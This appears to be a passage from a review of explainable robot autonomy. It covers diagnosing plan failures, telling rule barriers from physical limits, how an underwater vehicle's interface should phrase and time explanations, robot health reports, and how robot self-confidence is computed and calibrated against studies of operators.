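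To find the cause, Crosscheck first looks for the earliest point at which the activity no longer fits. Changing anything the scheduler placed after that point would not help. To find it, Crosscheck reruns the scheduler with only some of the higher-priority activities, halves the range in which the failure must lie, and repeats. For an activity with 64 possible points of failure, this takes about six runs.

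Crosscheck then works out when each constraint would allow the activity. For example, one constraint may allow it only between 9 and 11, while another requires the rover's arm, which is free only after 12. If each constraint alone leaves some time, the tool tries them in pairs, then in threes, and so on until it finds a combination that leaves none. With many constraints the search could take very long, but in realistic plans no conflicting group had more than three constraints.

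The answer often suggests what to change. In one example, an activity's permitted start times clashed with the rover's radio sessions. Planners can seldom change how an activity interacts with the radio, but they can widen the start times. In another, the activity required the drill to be stowed and nothing earlier in the plan had stowed it. If the problem is a shortage of energy, Crosscheck lists the earlier activities in order of energy use. The list can mislead because it includes activities from before the battery was last full, which can't have caused the shortage.

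Agrawal and colleagues wrote before the rover landed, when science planners were trying Crosscheck in weekly sessions. The planners could usually tell what to change from its short notes alone. Some found terms such as "valid intervals" unfamiliar, and new users would need training. The paper gives no figures and no comparison with planners working without the tool, so it is not known how much time Crosscheck saves or how many mistakes it prevents.

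### Impossible or not allowed?

A barrier can include both walls and rules. The planner may treat them identically, but the operator needs to tell them apart because someone with the right authority can lift a rule.

Li, Siva and colleagues (2023), in *Failure Explanation in Privacy-Sensitive Contexts*, built a system for medical settings that rejects routes that would bring the robot close enough to overhear a conversation or film a patient. The software adds a circular obstacle to the map around each person, with a radius of 1 m in a hallway, 1.25 m in a common area and 1.5 m in an office. If these obstacles block every route, it constructs a barrier and draws it on the map.

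The 450 trials took place in a simulated building, with two or three people placed at random. The robot could reach all its destinations when the building was empty. With people present, it found no permitted route in 25 trials, 19 of them with people in the hallway. Proving that no permitted route existed took 1.6 seconds on average, while finding a route in the other trials took less than a tenth of a second.

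In all 25 cases, the robot could physically have reached its goal. If it reported only "no path exists", a nurse looking down a clear hallway might conclude it was broken and steer it by hand past a private conversation, which the rule is meant to prevent. If the robot gave privacy as the reason, she could wait, ask the people to move, or decide that an urgent delivery justified an exception.

The drawing helps only if the nurse recognises the circles as privacy zones. Li and colleagues had not yet tested the drawing on users, and they left the robot's verbal explanation of whose zones were in the way for future work. Such a message would need care, since naming a patient who is talking to a doctor could breach the patient's privacy.

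Wording can also make a rule sound like a physical limit. Sreedharan and colleagues imagine a taxi service that can't collect four friends in one car because of a new city regulation. They suggest explaining that the taxi can't hold more than two passengers and adding a note about the regulation. Without the note, a customer would think the car was too small.

Safety margins cause the same confusion in robots. If engineers require 5 cm of clearance on each side, a robot 0.60 m wide needs a 0.70 m doorway. Its planner would treat a 0.65 m doorway as blocked, although the robot would fit. The margin is a rule, so a supervisor might allow the robot to go through slowly with somebody watching.

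A robot can tell which kind of obstacle it faces by planning twice, once with the rules and once without. It must not execute the second plan, as with the nuclear inspector's dry run.

| With the rules | Without the rules | What the robot can report |
|---|---|---|
| Proved that no path exists | Found a path | "I'm not allowed to go there." |
| Proved that no path exists | Proved that no path exists | "I can't physically get there." |
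| Proved that no path exists | Ran out of time | "No permitted route exists. I don't know whether an exception would help." |
| Ran out of time | Found a path | "I know a route, but it breaks a rule. There may be a permitted one." |
| Ran out of time | Ran out of time | "I found no route in 10 seconds. There may be one." |

The pump belongs in the first row. One of the two doorways is too narrow, but the robot could use the other if the rule didn't forbid it, so "impossible" would be the wrong word.

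### Who needs which answer

The operator should get the message about the smallest change that would open a path, because she has to decide what happens next. She can ask for an exception, send a narrower robot or leave the pump for another day. She also needs to know whether the robot has proved that no path exists or ran out of time while searching.

The maintainer gets more from seeing the barrier drawn on the map, with its measurements and the obstacles it contains. Every proof depends on the map, and he is best placed to notice an error in it. For example, the map may show the first doorway as 0.75 m wide because the robot measured it while the door was half open. He also needs the grid spacing and the safety margin, because either could have closed a gap on the map that exists in the building.

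One failed search is weak evidence for an inspector. She may want to know that the robot will never use the emergency exit, whatever its goal and wherever the furniture is. The simplified problem comes closest to this assurance, because it shows that the two doors alone keep the robot out of the anteroom. The inspector can check this herself with a tape measure and a copy of the site rules. But this explanation, like the model checking of the nuclear rover's agent, covers only the software's choices, not whether the wheels follow them.

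The message about the anteroom helps least here, since all three would still have to ask why the robot can't get in. It would be more useful if the battery were the problem, because the maintainer could tell from the first unreachable place roughly where the charge runs out.

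## An underwater vehicle that answers questions: when to explain and in what words

A robot that has an accurate explanation can still give it too late, or in words the operator misunderstands. Both are risks with an autonomous underwater vehicle, an uncrewed craft that maps the seabed or inspects pipelines and the bases of wind turbines. The operator cannot see the vehicle, so she follows its predicted path on a map and receives messages over an acoustic link, which carries little data and often fails.

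When an underwater vehicle leaves its course and spirals upward, it may be surfacing for a GPS fix, which it cannot get underwater. An operator who suspects a fault might abort the mission unnecessarily, wasting expensive time at sea. Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2023), in *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, warn that even valid behaviour can confuse operators into aborting. But if the vehicle is climbing because it has sprung a leak, an operator who assumes it needs a GPS fix could lose it.

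### An expert's commentary becomes an answer

*Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) describes MIRIAM, a chat interface that answers operators' questions during an underwater vehicle's mission. The team developed it at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh with SeeByte, which makes software for these vehicles.

To build it, the researchers had an expert watch videos of missions and explain aloud why the vehicle took each action. They turned this commentary into a tree of possible causes. The upper part contains broad causes, such as a GPS fix, and the lower part adds details, such as the purpose of the fix.

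In one example, the operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling up. MIRIAM compares the tree with the vehicle's status and mission history, and finds two causes that fit. The vehicle could be getting a GPS fix or moving to its safe depth of 5 metres. MIRIAM gives both, each with "medium confidence", which means a probability of 40 to 80 per cent. "High" means above 80 per cent and "low" means below 40. The operator waits for more data and asks again, and MIRIAM now answers with high confidence that the vehicle is getting a GPS fix. If she asks what the fix is for, MIRIAM answers that it will improve the data from the survey about to start.

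She can also ask why something is *not* happening. In another example, she notices that the vehicle has gone a long time without a fix. MIRIAM replies that the vehicle is not allowed to get one on its way to the next point, so she can tell that the gap is normal and no cause for worry.

These answers come from the expert's account of the vehicle, not from its control software. The method can therefore work with almost any control software, including neural networks that people can't interpret, but the answers may not be faithful to the software's actual reasons. The nuclear rover's Explainer would look up the belief that triggered a change of plan, whereas MIRIAM works out which of the expert's causes best fits the data. Suppose the expert never saw a leak in the videos, so the tree has no branch for one. If a leaking vehicle climbed just before a survey, MIRIAM could rule out the other listed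 causes and report a GPS fix with high confidence. An interface like this should be able to answer that none of its listed causes fits well.

### Several brief reasons or one detailed reason?

In *Explainable Autonomy*, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) tested how many reasons MIRIAM should give and in how much detail. They called the number of reasons "completeness" and the level of detail "soundness", terms they took from an earlier study of song recommendations.

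The 21 participants worked with software for underwater vehicles, and included operators and engineers. Seven people saw each style of answer. Everyone watched three mission videos in which an operator asked MIRIAM questions. In one video, the operator asked the same question twice, and the most likely reason changed between answers. The table shows average ratings from 1 to 7, except for trust, which is a percentage.

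| | Several detailed reasons | One detailed reason | Several brief reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand how the vehicles work | 5.05 | 4.81 | 5.57 |
| Helped me understand what they were doing | 5.57 | 5.19 | 6.14 |
| Worth reading | 5.76 | 5.62 | 6.24 |
| Satisfaction | 5.56 | 5.51 | 6.06 |
| Trust | 77% | 68% | 72% |

Giving several brief reasons scored highest on every measure except trust, but only the two differences in understanding were statistically significant. The participants probably already knew why a vehicle needs a GPS fix, so the extra detail taught them little and took longer to read. In the study of song recommendations, where users needed no special knowledge, people understood most when given many detailed reasons. A trainee operator might also need that detail.

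Giving only one reason caused trouble when the most likely reason changed. People who had seen both possibilities from the start could see one ruled out, but to those who had seen only one, MIRIAM must have seemed to contradict its earlier answer. Still, the one-reason group's understanding of how the vehicles work rose with each video and ended up the highest of the three groups. Giving one detailed reason at a time may therefore suit training, or a long mission with no urgent decisions.

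The evidence is thin. The groups were small, and the published figures pool each person's answers to the three videos. The statistical tests seem to treat those answers as coming from different people, which would make the result look more certain than it is. Participants rated their own understanding. None of them had to decide whether to abort a mission, so the study doesn't show whether brief reasons would prevent unnecessary aborts, or whether operators who read them would still abort when the vehicle really was in trouble.

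A study of a kitchen robot supports keeping explanations short, but shows that they can be too short to be useful. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, described surprising actions to 33 people, such as going to the dishwasher before collecting the dirty cups. Participants rated the usefulness of six explanations from 1 to 5. An explanation with only the circumstances that led to the action scored 4.4. Adding an unnecessary further action to the explanation lowered the score to 4.1, and long accounts of the robot's beliefs or intentions scored 3.9 and 3.3. But explanations that gave only the robot's overall goal or its current action scored 1.6 and 1.5. Similarly, "I am carrying out the survey" would be an almost useless explanation of why the underwater vehicle is spiralling.

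### Should it say "probably"?

Chiyah Garcia and colleagues considered having MIRIAM express uncertainty in words such as "likely" or "probable", as weather forecasters do. Informal feedback from users suggested that these words might reduce confidence in the reports, so the researchers thought they might not suit critical, high-risk work. They left the best wording to future research. MIRIAM's later examples put a label such as "(medium confidence)" after each reason.

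Lower confidence isn't always bad, though, because an operator should be less sure of a reason that has a 50 per cent chance of being wrong. She may, however, conclude that the whole interface is unreliable and also ignore reasons given with high confidence. A label attached to one reason may help her doubt only that reason, but no study has compared labels with words like "probably" for these operators.

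The labels can also mislead, because "medium confidence" can describe both a likely reason and one close to even odds. A single reason with medium confidence could have a probability of 79 per cent. But if two reasons both have medium confidence and only one can be true, each must have at least 40 per cent, so neither can have more than 60. It would be clearer to write "GPS fix or move to safe depth, can't tell yet". The operator would then also know that waiting may settle the question, which matters more to her here than a number.

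Fixed wording helps too, because an operator who has learned what a phrase means can rely on it the next time. MIRIAM fills in prewritten sentences because its customers, such as the military and energy companies, prefer to avoid variation. A language model would write more fluently and could handle more questions, but Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, warn that one without access to the robot's logs may make up an answer. *Explainable reasoning for remote autonomous agents*, a Heriot-Watt thesis, compares both approaches for remote robots and reports that language models approximated a robot's behaviour satisfactorily. But the operator of a leaking vehicle needs to know the actual cause, even if the explanation is clumsily worded.

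### Explanation software that survives an update

The expert's tree goes out of date when developers add a behaviour to the vehicle. Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues tried to avoid this by training a surrogate model, a simpler program that learns to predict what the vehicle's software will do. When the software changes, developers can retrain the surrogate on new data.

Their surrogate used five facts, such as the current objective and whether the vehicle had found an obstacle, to predict which of six behaviours the vehicle was carrying out. They trained it on 5,056 examples from ten simulated missions. A second method estimated how much each fact contributed to the prediction, and the software turned the most important facts into a sentence. An operator could also ask what the vehicle would do if one of the facts were different.

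The surrogate identified about 90 per cent of behaviours correctly in simulation. It identified 99 per cent correctly in a trial with two uncrewed surface vessels on the Charles River in Boston, although that trial did not include one of the six behaviours. These figures measure how often the surrogate predicted the right behaviour, not how often its explanation was right. A surrogate could correctly predict an evasive turn but attribute the turn to the wrong fact.

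Gavriilidis and colleagues also show a false explanation that the software produced after a vessel had started its survey, apparently because the surrogate lacked some information that the vessel's own software had. An operator misled by this explanation might think the survey had not begun and abort it. Where the vehicle's software can report its current behaviour directly, it would be safer to send that report and use the surrogate only to explain the behaviour.

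Explanations can also come before launch, when operators have more time to read and no low-bandwidth link limits the message. *Supporting Explainable Planning and Human-Aware Mission Specification for Underwater Robots* (Lindsay, Ramírez-Duque and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that helps operators specify a mission, explains the resulting plan and lets them explore alternatives. The tool is still in development. If it worked well, an operator would know before launch that the vehicle would climb for a GPS fix before each survey, and the spiral would not surprise her.

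### Waiting for a question or speaking first

MIRIAM explains the vehicle's behaviour when the operator asks. This keeps the screen clear, but a busy operator may never ask, and an answer that needs new data from the vehicle has to wait for the link.

The software in *Plan Verbalisation for Robots Acting in Dynamic Environments* (Gavriilidis, Carreno and colleagues, 2021) instead reports on an underwater vehicle's plan without being asked. In one example, the software detects a water leak while the vehicle is turning a valve. It tells the operator that the valve job has been cancelled, that there is a high-risk leak, and that it is preparing another plan. It sends more messages as the vehicle surfaces for repair. The messages leave out how the software detects faults, to avoid overloading people, but the researchers did not test them on operators.

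The software also announces the start and end of every action. The example mission has 16 actions, so the operator would receive 32 messages even if nothing went wrong. The operator could easily miss a leak warning among them.

In *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues showed 186 people 16 videos of robots that succeeded, made errors, were unable to do something, were uncertain, took a poor path, broke a social norm or met unforeseen circumstances. Participants rated whether the robot should then apologise, explain why, describe what was happening, announce its next action, ask for help or carry on without comment. Explaining why was among the two highest-rated responses in every kind of situation except ordinary success.

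Their later study seems to contradict this. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues collected 1,893 questions that 100 people would want to ask a household robot. Only about a tenth were why-questions, and people rated their importance at 3.58 out of 5 on average, the second lowest of 12 categories. Questions about potential problems, such as what the robot would do if it dropped something, rated highest, at 4.01. But participants mostly saw robots completing their tasks. People may care about reasons mainly after something has gone wrong, and until then care more about what could go wrong. An operator with a healthy vehicle might similarly ask what it will do if it loses its position, and the interface should have an answer.

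Surprise is another useful trigger for explanations. In the kitchen study, each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3. If half the people at one level of surprise wanted one, about 77 per cent would want one at the next level up. Wang and colleagues therefore propose giving the robot a list of the actions people expect after each action. If its next action isn't on the list, the robot explains it, then adds it to the list so it won't explain the same thing twice.

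This rule has a dangerous gap for an underwater vehicle. The vehicle would explain the first time it spiralled up to get a GPS fix, then treat all later spirals as expected. If it next spiralled up because of a leak, it would give no explanation. The list should include the reason for each action, so that a familiar action with a new cause still triggers a message.

A language model could decide when to speak, but it might speak too often. In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024) gave several models descriptions of the 16 videos. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's, but it rated describing what is happening and announcing the next action 1.8 points higher than people did on a five-point scale. GPT-4 is now old, and newer models may judge this better. A robot could also watch the operator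 for signs of confusion. *When, What, and How to Explain?*, a summary of Wachowiak's research, describes detecting confusion from people's eye movements, so that a robot can explain before they ask.

Halilovic and Krivic work on fitting explanations to the person receiving them. In Robohub's *Interview with Amar Halilovic* (2025), Halilovic describes planning an explanation's timing, form and duration, and says that people's expectations change with urgency and after failures. So an operator might choose a detailed account on a quiet transit and a few words in an emergency. But preferences are an imperfect guide, since RoboLeader's users made their best decisions with a version they rated poorly.

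### Warning before the failure

A robot can sometimes explain a failure before it happens. LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, tested this with 186 people, who watched videos of a robot picking up a screw and putting it in a tray. The experimenter caused three kinds of failure. The robot reported them in one of three ways: it announced only that it had failed, named the step that had failed, or checked its assumptions as it worked and gave the cause before attempting the step.

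| | Announced failure | Named the failed step | Gave the cause in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis: screw bin empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Correct diagnosis: screw bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Correct diagnosis: tray out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |
| "Explained at an appropriate time" (1–7) | 3.8 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| People who preferred it | 7 | 49 | 127 |

The early message did best, but it also gave a better reason, so the experiment can't show how much the timing helped. Content also seems to have affected how people judged the timing. The two later messages came at the same moment, but people thought the one that named the failed step was better timed.

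A shallow reason could also mislead. When the bin was empty, the robot reported that it could not pick up a screw because it could not detect one. This was true, but 52 per cent of people concluded that there were screws in the bin and the robot had failed to see them. Only 5 per cent made that mistake when the robot said only that it had failed. Similarly, "I stopped because I could not find the valve" could lead an operator to look for a camera fault when the vehicle was at the wrong structure.

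A drawback of early warnings is that some predicted failures will never happen. One participant thought it reasonable for a robot to spend a little time trying to solve a problem before reporting it. An underwater vehicle could do that when it briefly loses track of its position, but it should report a leak immediately because the operator may need time to send a boat.

### What to put first

Each word takes longer to send over a low-bandwidth link. At 100 bits per second, for example, a message of 150 characters, at 8 bits each, takes 12 seconds to send, and the link may fail before the end. The vehicle could instead send a 64-bit code for the event, its cause and the time, which takes less than a second, and a computer on the ship could turn the code into a sentence. Delay matters because the situation may change before the operator reads the message.

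A busy operator may also read only the first few words. The message should therefore start with the event, followed by its consequence, the decision she has to make, and the reason. For the leak, it could read:

"Valve job stopped. Vehicle surfacing, 6 minutes. Send recovery boat? Water leak, high risk."

If she reads only the first two sentences, she still knows that the vehicle is coming up and roughly when. If the reason came first, she would have to work out for herself what a leak meant for the mission. For a GPS fix, the message could be:

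"Vehicle climbing. Survey starts 4 minutes late. No action needed. GPS fix."

"No action needed" is the part of the message most likely to prevent an unnecessary abort, so the vehicle should send it only when it has established the cause. If it can't tell a GPS fix from a fault, it should report that and ask the operator to decide whether to continue.

The reason comes last because she can often do without it, but sometimes her decision depends on it. She might send the boat at once for a leak but wait an hour for a weak battery. In such cases she needs the reason before she answers, so the vehicle should include it in the same message rather than wait for her to ask. If the link fails halfway, her screen should show that the message is incomplete. Otherwise, she may think there was nothing more to report.

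## Health reports and confidence in self-recovery

The nuclear white paper recommends that robots monitor their own health. To turn temperature and voltage readings into a health report, the software has to work out which readings indicate a fault, how long the affected part will last and whether the robot can finish its task. For example, an underwater vehicle's software has to detect a leak before it can warn the operator, and she needs to know how the leak will affect the mission before she can act on the warning.

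### From sensor readings to a health report

Software detects a fault by comparing a sensor reading with the value a healthy robot would produce doing the same thing. Suppose one of a robot's wheel motors draws 9 amps on a flat floor instead of the usual 6. The wheel may have a worn bearing. On a ramp, 9 amps might be normal, so the software also has to track what the robot is doing. If a second sensor shows that the wheel is also vibrating more than the others, a worn bearing becomes more likely.

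The software then estimates how long the bearing will last, which engineers call its remaining useful life. If the vibration is 4.0 mm/s, rises by 0.2 every hour and must not exceed 5.0, the bearing has (5.0 − 4.0) ÷ 0.2 = 5 hours left. But the rate is uncertain, and if it could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4 per hour, the bearing could last anywhere from 2.5 to 10 hours.

Whether this matters depends on the mission. If the robot needs three more hours to finish the inspection and one to drive back, 5 hours is enough and 2.5 is not. The report could read:

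"Rear left wheel bearing worn. Should last 5 hours, possibly only 2.5. Inspection and return need 4."

The operator can now cut the inspection to 90 minutes so that the robot gets back even in the worst case. She could not have learned any of this from "Bearing vibration 4.0 mm/s", though the maintainer will want that figure.

Many monitoring methods do not predict whether a decline in a robot's performance will affect the outcome of its task. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) discusses one such method, which tracks a robot's "vitals" as it works. Conlon et al. consider it valuable for spotting a decline, but point out that it does not predict the effect on the task.

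In *Symbiotic System of Systems Design for Safe and Resilient Autonomous Robotics in Offshore Wind Farms* (2021), Mitchell and colleagues at the ORCA Hub, a British research programme on robots for offshore energy, describe a robot that checks its own fitness during an inspection. Its software contains an ontology, a structured description of the robot's parts and how they depend on one another. The software uses the ontology to translate faults into failure modes, the ways in which the robot could stop working. It considers these when deciding how to continue the mission, and it keeps a remote operator informed.

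A robot that assesses its own condition can make mistakes that an outside inspector would not, because the fault may be in the equipment that does the checking. If the vibration sensor comes loose, its readings may fall, and the software may register this as an improvement in the bearing. The robot should therefore report a missing or implausible reading as "condition unknown". The operator might then treat the bearing much as she would a worn one, whereas she would have no reason to worry if the robot reported it as healthy.

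### How a robot computes its confidence

A worn bearing is only one thing that could stop the robot from finishing its task. To estimate its overall chances, the robot can simulate the rest of the task many times and compare the results with a standard that a person has set. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) develops this approach under the name "machine self-confidence".

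The running example is a delivery vehicle that must cross a road network without a pursuer catching it. It scores points for arriving and loses points for each step it takes and for getting caught. Its software simulates the trip, in one case 10,000 times, and records each run's score. If the standard is a score of zero, the vehicle meets it by arriving reasonably quickly without getting caught.

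The software could simply report the average score, but an average can hide a small chance of disaster. Israelsen and colleagues instead separate the runs that beat the standard from those that miss it. Let G be the average amount by which runs beat the standard, counting the others as zero, and S the average amount by which they fall short, counted in the same way. In its simplest form, the confidence score is

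C = (G − S) ÷ (G + S)

C ranges from −1, when every run misses the standard, to +1, when every run beats it. If half the runs beat the standard by 25 points and half miss it by 5, then G = 12.5, S = 2.5 and C = 10 ÷ 15, or about 0.67.

This vehicle misses its standard in half of the runs, though an operator could easily read its score of 0.67 as a two-thirds chance of success. The score is above 0.5 because the good runs are very good. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that quite different prospects can produce the same score, including a likely small gain combined with a very unlikely large loss. For tasks that simply succeed or fail, they suggest a version that compares only how often gains and losses occur, not their size. That version converts directly into a probability, which is what an operator needs if failure means losing the robot.

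A low score also does not reveal what is wrong. In one example from Israelsen and colleagues, every simulated run scored below zero, so the vehicle's complete lack of confidence was justified. The cause was that the planner had stopped before it found a good strategy, not that the road network was especially hard. An operator might cancel the trip if the road network were hard, but give the planner more time if the plan were unfinished. Israelsen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the quality of the planner's solution alongside the predicted outcome. They also propose three measures that are harder to compute: how well the robot's model matches reality, how well its goals match the user's, and how well it has done on similar tasks.

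### Stating confidence before and during a task

In an experiment by Israelsen and colleagues, 255 online participants supervised the delivery vehicle. They saw a map of each trip and had to approve or cancel the trip. They earned money for successful deliveries, lost a little for cancelling and a lot if the pursuer caught the vehicle. Participants who saw reports on both the predicted outcome and the planner's solution did significantly better than the other groups, and trusted the vehicle slightly more.

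Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, gave people more control. They recruited 155 people online to get a simulated robot across a grid with craters, which ended the task, and debris, which could knock the robot off course when it drove itself. Participants could see only the area around the robot and the parts it had already explored. They could let the robot drive itself, steer it or abort the mission. They started each task with 5 bonus points and lost all 5 if the robot hit a crater, 3 if they aborted, and 0.1 for each move they made by hand.

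Before some tasks, the robot stated its confidence in driving itself to the goal, on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". Some participants received statements based on 100 simulations of the task, while others received statements picked at random to imitate a robot that judges itself poorly. Every participant also did some tasks without a statement.

Teams failed significantly less often with the simulation-based statements than with none, a moderate effect. They also aborted more missions, so some of the improvement came from people giving up before the robot reached a crater. That may be the right decision if the robot is expensive. Participants did more of the steering themselves when the robot reported bad or very bad confidence. Their trust rose slightly but not significantly, whereas *‘I’m Confident This Will End Poorly’* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) reports increased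 trust in an online study of a navigation task.

Worryingly, participants tended to follow the statements whether or not they were accurate. A robot that reports "very good confidence" at random can apparently persuade people to let it drive into a crater. The labels are also vague. A score of 0.67 counts as "good", so the delivery vehicle that missed its standard half the time would have reported good confidence.

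Confidence can also go out of date. A robot that had good reason to predict an easy trip may find a crate in its way ten minutes later. Rerunning its simulations constantly would take a lot of computing. In their 2024 paper, Conlon and colleagues had the robot rerun them only when its position was unlikely given its earlier predictions. The robot saves the positions it predicted for each moment of the trip and regularly checks its actual position against them. The check gives the total probability of all positions less likely than the one observed. For example, if the robot was predicted to be 3 metres along its path, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and is actually at 4 metres, the result is a little under 0.05. If the result falls below a chosen threshold, the robot runs new simulations from where it is.

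The researchers tested the check 20 times in each of three situations, both in simulation and with a real wheeled robot in a laboratory. The table shows the average match between prediction and reality, where 1 is a perfect match.

| | Simulated robot | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult ground that the robot knew about | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Difficult ground that it did not know about | 0.16 | 0.60 |
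| Unexpected obstacle blocking the path | 0.08 | 0.26 |

Difficult ground slowed the robot in both of the first two rows, but lowered the match only when the robot had not expected it. The match therefore shows whether the difficulty was expected, and only unexpected difficulty makes the robot's earlier confidence out of date.

In the simulated tests, the check took 0.003 seconds, while new simulations averaged 46 seconds. A lower threshold saves computing time but leaves the operator with an old estimate for longer. Meanwhile, the robot should at least send a status report, such as "Blocked. Reassessing."

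In ten demonstrations with the real robot, the researchers put a cardboard box in its path. The robot stopped, reassessed and reported "very bad confidence". After the supervisor drove it around the box and handed back control, it reported "very good confidence" and finished the trip. The supervisor was the paper's first author, who knew exactly what the reports meant, so the demonstrations show that the system works but not that it would help anyone else. *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission* describes a study in which 21 people worked with a live robot of this kind while doing other tasks, but gives no results.

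### Try alone or call for help?

The robot could not get past the box because the researchers had not programmed it to drive around obstacles. Many other robots can try to recover on their own, for example by backing out of a gap or restarting a camera. Israelsen and colleagues mention an underwater vehicle designed to diagnose itself and reconfigure its own systems. A robot with such abilities has to decide whether to attempt a recovery or call a person.

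Let a be the cost of trying, p the chance that the attempt succeeds, L the loss if it fails, and h the cost of getting help. Trying alone costs a for certain, plus L with probability 1 − p. The robot should try alone if

a + (1 − p)L < h

Suppose a = 1, L = 100 and h = 11, in minutes of lost work. The robot should then try alone only if 1 + 100(1 − p) < 11, which means its chance of success, p, must be above 0.90.

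Suppose the robot estimates its chance of recovery at 0.95. Its expected loss from trying is 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 minutes, which is less than the 11 minutes lost by calling, so it tries. If the true chance is 0.80, the expected loss is 1 + 0.20 × 100 = 21 minutes, almost twice the loss from calling. Over 100 such faults, the robot would fail about 20 times instead of the predicted 5, and lose about 2,100 minutes instead of the 1,100 it would have lost by calling every time.

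| Stated chance | True chance | What the robot does | Expected loss | Loss with the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | Tries alone | 6 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | Tries alone | 21 | 11 |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | Calls for help | 11 | 6 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | Calls for help | 11 | 11 |

Too little confidence also wastes time, but less of it. The robot in the third row wastes 5 minutes per fault, compared with 10 for the robot in the second row.

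The required confidence depends heavily on what happens after a failed attempt. If restarting a camera fails, the robot has usually lost only the time it took and can still call for help. L is then the 11 minutes that help takes, and trying is worthwhile whenever p is above about 0.09. But if a failed attempt could tip the robot off a walkway and L is 1,000, p has to be above 0.99. A single confidence threshold for all faults would either prevent worthwhile camera restarts or allow recovery attempts on the walkway that are too risky.

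The cost of help also varies. It is high on a wind platform if a technician has to come by boat, and it rises when several robots call the same operator at once. Driverless cars have already flooded remote staff with requests. If help is likely to arrive late or fail, h must also include the resulting loss.

The rule also treats injury as a loss like any other, which many people would reject. Engineers can deal with this by forbidding some recoveries, such as any that move the robot towards a person, and applying the rule only to the rest.

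### Checking confidence against what happens

An operator cannot tell from a single recovery whether 0.95 was the right figure, because a robot with a true chance of 0.80 also succeeds most of the time. She needs a record of many attempts. If the robot is well calibrated, about 95 per cent of the attempts it rated at 0.95 will have succeeded.

To measure this, engineers can group the attempts by stated confidence and find the gap between the average stated confidence and the actual success rate in each group. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, with more weight given to larger groups. For a robot that always states a confidence of 0.95 and succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the error is 0.15.

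Israelsen and colleagues recommend the Brier score, which doesn't need groups. For each attempt, it takes the stated chance, subtracts 1 for a success or 0 for a failure, and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. The overconfident robot scores 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.95² = 0.18. If it correctly stated 0.80 every time, it would score 0.8 × 0.20² + 0.2 × 0.80² = 0.16. The scores are so close that an engineer who saw only the Brier score might overlook the overconfidence, even though it is enough to make the robot choose wrongly every time.

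A robot's confidence in self-recovery can also be well calibrated overall but dangerously wrong about particular faults. For example, a robot might try to recover from 90 camera faults, succeeding 99 per cent of the time, and from 10 stuck wheels, succeeding 60 per cent of the time. It would succeed in about 95 per cent of all attempts, so its confidence would be almost perfectly calibrated overall if it reported 0.95 every time. But 0.95 is much too high for a stuck wheel, when trying alone takes an expected 41 minutes and calling for help takes 11.

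The robot's confidence therefore also has to distinguish likely successes from likely failures. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich measure both properties in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*. They measure the second by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure. The robot that always states 0.95 would get 0.5, no better than guessing. They also trained a second program to correct the robot's first assessment. On a simulated navigation task and a robot-arm task, this program calibrated the assessments as well as existing methods did. It also distinguished successes from failures very well, even when the original assessment was much worse at it.

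Running more simulations makes the estimate more precise, but it is not a substitute for this record. With ten simulated runs, the number Conlon and colleagues used in 2024, a robot whose true chance of success is 0.80 will succeed in every run about 11 per cent of the time. But if the simulation assumes a dry floor and the real one is oily, ten thousand runs will repeat the same mistake. Israelsen and colleagues make this point about their own method, since most of its data come from the robot's model of the task. They compare the danger to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who are bad at something overestimate how good they are.

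Building the record takes time, because a reliable robot has few faults. In 20 attempts, a robot with a success rate of 0.95 would fail once on average, and one with a rate of 0.80 would fail four times. This difference is useful, but the less reliable robot would still fail no more than once in about 7 per cent of such series. Engineers could build the record faster by pooling data from identical robots or by causing harmless faults on purpose.

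The recover-or-call rule also leaves a gap in the robot's record. If the robot calls for help whenever its confidence is below 0.90, there is no data on whether it would have succeeded in those cases. Its record can therefore show overconfidence but will rarely show underconfidence. Tests in a safe place can provide the missing data. Someone other than the robot should also judge whether each attempt succeeded, because a robot that counts a wheel as free when the motor is turning would count a wheel spinning in mud as a success.

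### When showing confidence changes nothing

Even if the confidence is informative, it may not help the person who sees it. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, had 56 psychology students steer a simulated ship to avoid collisions, with advice from an automated aid. Of the 40 scenarios, 32 required a turn, and the aid recommended the wrong direction in 8 of these. Half the students also saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation.

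| Scenario | Confidence shown | Advice that was right | How often students followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 9 of 9 | 81% |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 8 of 11 | 73% |
| Hard | 65–69% | 7 of 12 | 64% |

Seeing the confidence numbers made no significant difference to how often students followed the advice, how far they stayed from the other ship or how much they trusted the aid. When the advice was wrong, students who saw the numbers followed it 61 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the others. That difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that the numbers helped.

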